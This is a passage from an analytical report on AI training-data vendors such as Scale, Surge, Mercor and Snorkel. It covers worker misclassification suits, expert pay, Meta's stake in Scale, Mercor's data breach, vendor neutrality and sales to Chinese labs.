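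Scale faced such a case over Outlier. Former worker Steve McKinney alleged in San Francisco Superior Court that the company had promised $25 to $40 an hour and then used algorithms to reduce payments, according to New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025). King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* reports that Scale has since agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle misclassification claims in California, while denying liability. King & Siegel, a law firm looking for clients with similar claims, sees the payment as a sign that Scale feared losing, but Scale may equally have wanted to avoid the cost of a trial. The settlement equals about 1.4% of Scale's 2024 revenue, which is too small to force a change in how the company hires. A judge must approve a class settlement before workers receive anything.

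The case against Surge began on May 20, 2025. Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025) describes a proposed class action alleging that Surge deliberately misclassified annotators and so denied them the minimum wage, overtime and breaks. The plaintiffs' lawyers at Clarkson Law Firm say workers had little or no control over their projects, pay or deadlines. The suit also names Chen personally. Surge calls it "without merit". Contrary Research's August 2026 profile describes the case as ongoing.

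*AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit* (Morse, 2026) reports a third dispute, in which a hiring startup that supplies AI trainers to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta asked a federal judge in Texas in June 2026 to send a worker's misclassification claim to arbitration. Companies often use arbitration to make workers bring their claims one at a time. It is also private, so if the judge agreed, the case might never reach a public trial and outsiders would learn much less about how the startup treats its trainers.

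The known suits against Mercor concern privacy more than pay. *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* (Bindley, 2026) reports that the company faced at least seven class actions by late April 2026, following a data breach. The breach allegedly exposed recorded job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers. The screenshots also suggest that Mercor closely monitors people it treats as independent contractors, and control over the work is part of California's test for contractor status. The allegations remain unproven.

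### Does Snorkel pay its experts more?

Ratner told Reuters that Snorkel can pay experts better and still earn healthy margins because it sells data products instead of charging for hours. His reasoning is sound, but the arrangement doesn't require a vendor to share its gains with experts. Suppose a lab will pay $1,000 for a finished task. A vendor that needs five expert hours at $100 each keeps $500. If better software cuts the work to three hours, the vendor can pay $130 an hour, spend $390 and keep $610. The expert's hourly rate rises by 30%, but the expert earns less per task and must do more tasks to earn more overall. The vendor could also continue paying $100 an hour and keep $700.

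Published pay rates don't show that Snorkel AI pays experts more than its competitors do. Snorkel AI's *Data Annotator*, a job advertisement taken down in February 2025, offered people with a master's degree or doctorate $50 for each accepted question and $10 for each review of another contributor's question, and said they could easily make $50 an hour. Snorkel AI's *Expert Contributor*, an advertisement for physicians from about the same time, offered $80 for each accepted question. Its competitor Data Annotation later advertised a range for medical specialists that starts at about $80 and goes up to $150. The comparison is rough because the two companies' advertisements are more than a year apart and Snorkel's predate its current business.

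Paying for accepted work also puts the risk of rejection on the expert. Someone who writes one question an hour, at $50 per accepted question, earns $25 an hour if half are accepted. Snorkel reduced this risk for the physicians by promising them at least $20 for every question they submitted. They would average $50 an hour if half of their questions were accepted.

Snorkel AI's *Join our expert community*, a more recent recruiting page for mathematicians, promises pay "for your expertise, not your hours". Experts see each task's price before they start, which is an advantage over a rate that the company can cut later. But the page lists no prices, and it says the average task takes between 60 and 390 minutes. A 390-minute task would have to pay $325 to match $50 an hour.

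The mathematicians are also contractors, and Snorkel doesn't currently accept residents of California, its home state. The page gives no reason, but the obvious guess is that Snorkel wants to avoid the state's employment test. The exclusion would also keep out the workers best placed to challenge their contractor status.

A job posting on OpenTrain AI, a freelance marketplace, suggests that Snorkel's rates may have risen, but also that some of the money may not reach the people doing the work. It lists pay of $74 to $127 for each accepted submission on a Snorkel project, but offers freelancers $35 per label to work through someone else's Snorkel account. The posting isn't Snorkel's, and its figures are unverified. If it is genuine, a middleman was trying to keep more than half of the fee, and the identity checks Snorkel promises for every expert could be evaded. That would matter to customers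 as much as to workers, because customers are paying for the credentials of the person named on the account.

Contributors' accounts of Snorkel are few and mixed. One person wrote in Glassdoor's *Subject Matter Expert (SME) Interview* (2025) that, a few weeks after onboarding, Snorkel assigned them to a different project at half the pay rate they had interviewed for. In Glassdoor's *Abusive Leadership that Hides from Responsibility* (2026), another said a project leader had insulted them and that Snorkel removed their access to work after they complained. A third reviewer, in June 2026, praised the pay and projects but warned that payment could be late.

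Anonymous reviews are weak evidence, and the angriest one gives only one side of a dispute. Snorkel's reply to that review is more informative, because its chief people officer apologized and wrote that "scaling the operational side has not always kept pace" with the growth of the expert network. This is consistent with the complaint about late payment and with an employee's May 2026 review, which described operational struggles and heavy staff attrition.

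There seem to be no publicly known labor lawsuits against Snorkel, but this is weak evidence of how it treats people. Snorkel has run a large expert network for a much shorter time than Scale or Surge, and the cases against those two companies arose in California, where Snorkel isn't recruiting mathematicians. Snorkel could support Ratner's claim by publishing the share of its revenue that goes to experts and what they earn per hour worked, including time spent on rejected tasks and unpaid training.

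## How labs and vendors depend on each other after Meta's investment in Scale AI

A data vendor can learn a great deal about a lab's plans from its orders. If a lab asks for 5,000 tasks on company tax returns, the vendor's staff can guess that it is working on an accounting agent. The tasks the lab keeps after a trial show which mistakes its current model makes. Rubrics are even more sensitive because they specify what the lab rewards in training. A rival with those rubrics could train its own model to the same standard. Customers also hand over unreleased model outputs, safety data and roadmaps, according to Sacra's *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus*.

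The Chinese company Tencent prepared a request for training data on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems, according to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk. Anyone who saw that list would know where Tencent hoped to improve. Scale's Fenkell (2026) makes the same point in *Training Data Is a National Security Asset*, a post on the company's blog, writing that data carries "the priorities of the labs that commissioned it". Fenkell is arguing against sales to Chinese labs, but the reasoning applies just as well to a vendor that an American rival partly owns.

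### Meta's stake and the customers that left

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, and Scale's co-founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. The shares carry no votes, according to 新浪财经's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026), a Chinese financial news item. That offers rival labs only limited reassurance, because the same item describes Wang as both Scale's chairman and Meta's chief AI officer. He would therefore have a duty to Scale's business while working for a competitor of its other customers.

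Scale replied that it remained independent, and even Snorkel AI acknowledges that reply on its page comparing the two companies. There seems to be no public evidence that Meta has obtained another lab's data through Scale. But customers can't check this from outside, and the labs that left didn't need proof of a leak, because several other vendors were competing for the work.

Sacra reports that Google had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale in 2025, equal to 23% of Scale's 2024 revenue. According to the blog post *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*, Reuters reported that Google planned to leave because it worried that strategic and technical information would leak. Within days, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was also phasing out its work with Scale.

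It is unclear whether Google or OpenAI has resumed work with Scale. Faisal (2026) writes in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* that Scale's frontier data team works for some of the biggest labs, "including OpenAI and Google". The article also says that several clients "paused" their business in 2025, so some may have returned. But it is a second-hand account of a Business Insider report, and its mention of OpenAI and Google may refer to the team's traditional customers. Five days earlier, 新浪财经 (Sina Finance) listed Scale's customers as the accounting firm EY, the Mayo Clinic, the US Department of Defense and Meta, the only AI lab named. Meta clearly remained a customer. Google and OpenAI at least cut back in 2025, and neither they nor Scale appears to have confirmed a new contract.

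### Scale turns to enterprises and governments

About a month after the deal, Scale laid off 200 full-time employees, or 14% of its workforce, and stopped working with 500 contractors. The interim chief executive, Jason Droege, told staff that the data business had hired too many people too quickly, according to OODA Loop, which draws on Bloomberg. That may be part of the reason, but losing customers as large as Google probably contributed too. Scale also said it would hire in enterprise and government sales.

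If the 200 people laid off were 14% of the workforce, Scale had about 1,400 employees before the layoffs and 1,200 after. Faisal puts the number at roughly 1,300 in mid-2026, so Scale seems to have added some people since.

In July 2026 Scale appointed Francis deSouza, formerly chief operating officer of Google Cloud, as chief executive from August 10. Dina (2026) reports in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* that Scale's applications business, which builds AI systems for companies and governments, was on track to overtake its data business within 18 months. The Mayo Clinic and the law firm Simpson Thacher recently signed up. In *The Anatomy of AI Deployment*, a Scale blog post, Mohamed says the company's advice to governments draws on "dozens of production deployments" but doesn't say how much they earn.

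Business Insider reported on December 3, 2026 that Scale had cut dozens of jobs from its frontier data team. A Scale spokesperson said the company was still investing in that business and was restructuring the team to better serve "our AI lab and enterprise customers." Scale evidently still sells to some labs, but it expects most of its growth to come from elsewhere.

Meta's investment probably explains only part of Scale's decline. Scale had built its business on large pools of general annotators, and labs were already moving toward smaller groups of experts. Without figures for Scale's sales to each lab, outsiders can't tell how much of the decline came from lost trust and how much from this change in demand.

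### Who gained from Scale's losses

Mercor has the most direct claim to have gained from the deal, although the evidence comes from its chief executive, Brendan Foody. In June 2025 he said turbulence at Scale had led to a surge of customer inquiries, according to TBPN Digest's *Mercor CEO Brendan Foody* (2025). Mercor had been growing by an average of 45% a month for a year. If that is a compound rate, Mercor grew 86-fold over the year, nearly all of it before Meta's investment, so the deal sped up growth that was already well under way.

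Scale has also sued its competitor Mercor, alleging that a former Scale employee took more than 100 confidential documents about customer strategies and other matters before joining Mercor, according to Zeff in *Sources*. Whether or not the allegation is true, employees who leave a vendor can take a lab's secrets with them.

Surge was also well placed to gain work, because labs that already used it could have sent it more without vetting a new supplier. The wiki article *Surge AI* names OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic as customers. There are no public figures for how much work they moved.

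The case that Snorkel benefits from Meta's investment in Scale AI is much weaker. Snorkel AI's *The Fragmented Frontier* (2025), published three weeks after the deal, argues that specialized vendors such as Snorkel would benefit. But it names no customer that switched, and it describes Snorkel's market as smaller businesses and regulated industries, not frontier labs.

The timing also suggests that Snorkel gained little of Scale's work at first. In September 2025, three months after Google and OpenAI reportedly began to pull back from Scale, Snorkel's annualized run rate was only about $20 million and the company was laying off staff. Even a quarter of the $200 million Google had planned to spend with Scale would have been worth $50 million a year to Snorkel. Most of the work that first left Scale must have gone to other vendors or to the labs' own teams. Snorkel may have won some of it later,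 as its run rate rose to $375 million, but growing demand for expert data and RL environments could explain that rise by itself.

### The Mercor breach

A vendor can expose a lab's secrets even if no lab owns a stake in it. In March 2026, attackers used a maintainer's stolen credentials to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM, an open-source library that many companies use to connect software to AI models. The versions were available for about 40 minutes, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*, but that was long enough to affect Mercor. In *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, Nolan (2026) reports that the company confirmed the breach.

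One of the class actions over experts' personal data covers more than 40,000 people, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The Next Web also reports that the attack exposed labs' training methods, but this is less certain because Mercor had not confirmed the full extent of the breach and the labs were still investigating.

Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI kept its projects running while it checked whether its proprietary datasets had leaked, and said that its users' data was unaffected, according to Benzinga. Anthropic also investigated. Meta was perhaps able to respond most severely because it owned almost half of Scale, another vendor, whereas OpenAI had recently cut back its work with Scale and may have had less spare capacity elsewhere.

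*OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) reported in July that Meta's suspension was still in force. Mercor grew quickly anyway. The Information, which saw Mercor's financial documents, puts the company's gross revenue for the first half of 2026 at $614 million. A run rate of $2 billion in June implies revenue of about $167 million that month, or 27% of the half-year total, so sales were still climbing steeply three months after the attack.

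Labs therefore seem to have forgiven Mercor's security failure more readily than Meta's stake in Scale. One explanation is that a vendor can repair its systems, but Scale can't remove Meta as an owner by itself. Another is that labs needed Mercor's experts too badly in 2026 to stop working with it, in which case its quick recovery reflects their dependence rather than their trust.

### How neutral are Snorkel and Mercor?

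Snorkel is not tied to one lab as closely as Scale is to Meta, but it has two connections that a cautious customer would ask about. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, is an investor in Snorkel through its venture arm, GV, and Snorkel is an enterprise partner of OpenAI. Neither connection gives one lab control of Snorkel, since the two labs compete and a venture investor would normally see a company's finances but not its customers' rubrics.

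The OpenAI partnership creates a subtler conflict. Snorkel has a commercial interest in companies adopting OpenAI's models and also publishes benchmarks that rank those models against Google's and Anthropic's.

Mercor's most important tie is to Nvidia, which designs the chips most labs use and develops its own open models. Mercor helps develop those models, according to The Information's *Nvidia Discusses Funding Its AI Data Supplier Mercor*. Nvidia and Salesforce then invested in Mercor's November 2026 funding round, according to EconoTimes' *Mercor’s $20 Billion Valuation Lifts Each Founder’s Estimated Wealth to $4.2 Billion* (2026), which cites Gulf News. Like Meta at Scale, Nvidia is both a customer and a part-owner. But the whole round was worth less than 4% of the company, so Nvidia's share of it must be small. Nvidia also has good reason not to antagonize labs that buy its chips.

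A vendor's other customers can matter to a lab as much as the vendor's owners. Foody writes of Mercor's work for labs and enterprises that "What we learn on one side makes us better on the other." Those lessons could be harmless to labs, such as how to write better rubrics. But Mercor also helps companies cut costs by training open models, which often takes revenue from the labs whose models they would otherwise use, so a lab would want to know which lessons Mercor applies to its enterprise work.

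Sales to China raise the same problem more sharply. Forbes estimated that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. According to Roko's Basilisk, that figure came from two entrepreneurs in the business. Mercor earned about 2% of its revenue from China in the second quarter of 2026. Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* reports that in December, during a public quarrel with the founders of micro1 and Scale, Foody put the share at under 1% and denied helping Chinese labs copy American models. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an Asian office and is seeking Chinese model developers as clients.

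The critics have their own interests. Scale refuses to sell to Chinese labs and wants military contracts, so it would gain if Congress penalized competitors that sell to them. Still, a low share of revenue doesn't resolve the labs' concern, because a single set of rubrics could reveal a valuable method while bringing in little money.

A lab could learn more about a vendor's neutrality from its contracts than from its list of shareholders. The lab would want to know whether the people who wrote its tasks may immediately write similar ones for a rival, and whether the vendor can reuse its rubrics. Snorkel is open about selling its ready-made datasets to competing labs, but neither Snorkel nor Mercor appears to have published an outside audit of how it keeps different clients' custom work separate.

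### A few customers with many suppliers

Vendors depend more on labs than the reverse. Makers of foundation models, the general models that others build on, supplied about 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to The Information. Its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with the newer labs Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab. Each customer's share of revenue isn't public, but it matters more than the total. A vendor can survive losing one of ten labs that each supply a similar share of its revenue, but it might not survive losing one of two that supply most of it.

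Snorkel has not published what share of its revenue comes from AI labs or from its largest customer. A contract as large as the one Google had planned with Scale would equal more than half of Snorkel's current revenue run rate, so one decision by a big lab could transform the company or badly damage it.

*Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025) reports that each leading lab was spending roughly $1 billion a year on data annotation by September 2025. The labs spread this spending among vendors, as the overlapping customer lists of Surge and Mercor show. A lab can therefore drop one supplier without halting its training, and each vendor sees only part of the lab's plans. But every additional vendor is another company that attackers can break into.

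Palazzolo notes that customers have also cut their spending on data vendors from time to time, and that some have tried doing more of the work themselves. In June 2026 Meta had engineers labeling data in its 6,500-person Applied AI unit, which staff called "the gulag", according to Stan's *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (2026). That month Meta also paused a program that collected data from employees for AI training, after privacy objections, according to IBTimes UK's *'Watching Really Smart People'* (2026).

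Meta did this even though it owned nearly half of Scale and had bought from Mercor until the breach, so it evidently saw some advantage in using its own people. Software engineers can write and check coding tasks without showing a vendor the company's plans. But they are expensive, and the revolt suggests that many didn't join Meta to label data. A lab is also unlikely to employ enough specialists, such as surgeons and tax lawyers, to cover every field it wants a model to learn. In-house work therefore threatens vendors most in coding, an important market for Snorkel, and least in the professions.

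Labs' in-house annotation teams may not last. Sacra's *From Scale to Specialist Infrastructure* cites xAI's layoffs of general annotators as a sign that such teams can shrink quickly once models can do the easy work. A lab that needs lawyers for three months may find it simpler to pay a vendor than to hire and then dismiss them.

### Enterprise and government work as protection

Mercor has reportedly told investors that startups and large companies will bring in more revenue than model makers by 2028, and that model makers will supply less than a third of its revenue by 2030. If revenue from model makers stayed flat, revenue from all other customers would have to grow about 20-fold to meet the 2030 forecast. If revenue from model makers doubled, the rest would have to grow about 40-fold. Mercor names the financial companies Citi, Blue Owl and Ramp as customers, but it made these forecasts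 while raising money, so they deserve some skepticism.

Mercor also expects the change to make it more profitable. Its gross margin was 33% in the second quarter of 2026, with about two-thirds of revenue going to contractors. It forecasts a gross margin of 56% by 2030. Companies may well pay more than labs for help with evaluation and deployment, because few have their own AI researchers.

Snorkel should have an advantage with enterprise customers, because it learned to work with private documents and long approval processes from years of selling software. But its enterprise business can't have been very large in September 2025, and Snorkel's rapid growth since then has probably made it more dependent on labs, while Scale and Mercor are trying to become less dependent on them.

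Enterprise work would help a vendor most if it lost one lab as a customer over a breach or a conflict of interest. It would help less in a general slump in AI spending, when companies might cancel their agent projects while labs cut their data budgets. Labs are also competing for enterprise customers. Anthropic's enterprise venture has bought a consultancy, according to The Information.

Government contracts are less exposed to such a slump, but they may force vendors to give up some customers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a joint report on Chinese AI models that American firms are helping to supply their training data. Representative Michael McCaul has said that vendors should not work for the US government while helping companies on a Pentagon blacklist develop AI, according to 观察者网's *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026). The article, citing a New York Post investigation,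 names Surge, Mercor, Turing and AfterQuery as American vendors doing business with Chinese firms. Surge has had small Army and Air Force contracts, and Mercor reportedly won a government contract in July 2026.

Mercor would have to give up only 1–2% of its revenue for access to government work. AfterQuery would face a harder choice because it has at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers. Snorkel already has the US Air Force as a customer and isn't one of the four companies named, so a ban would probably cost it little, though it doesn't publish a full customer list.
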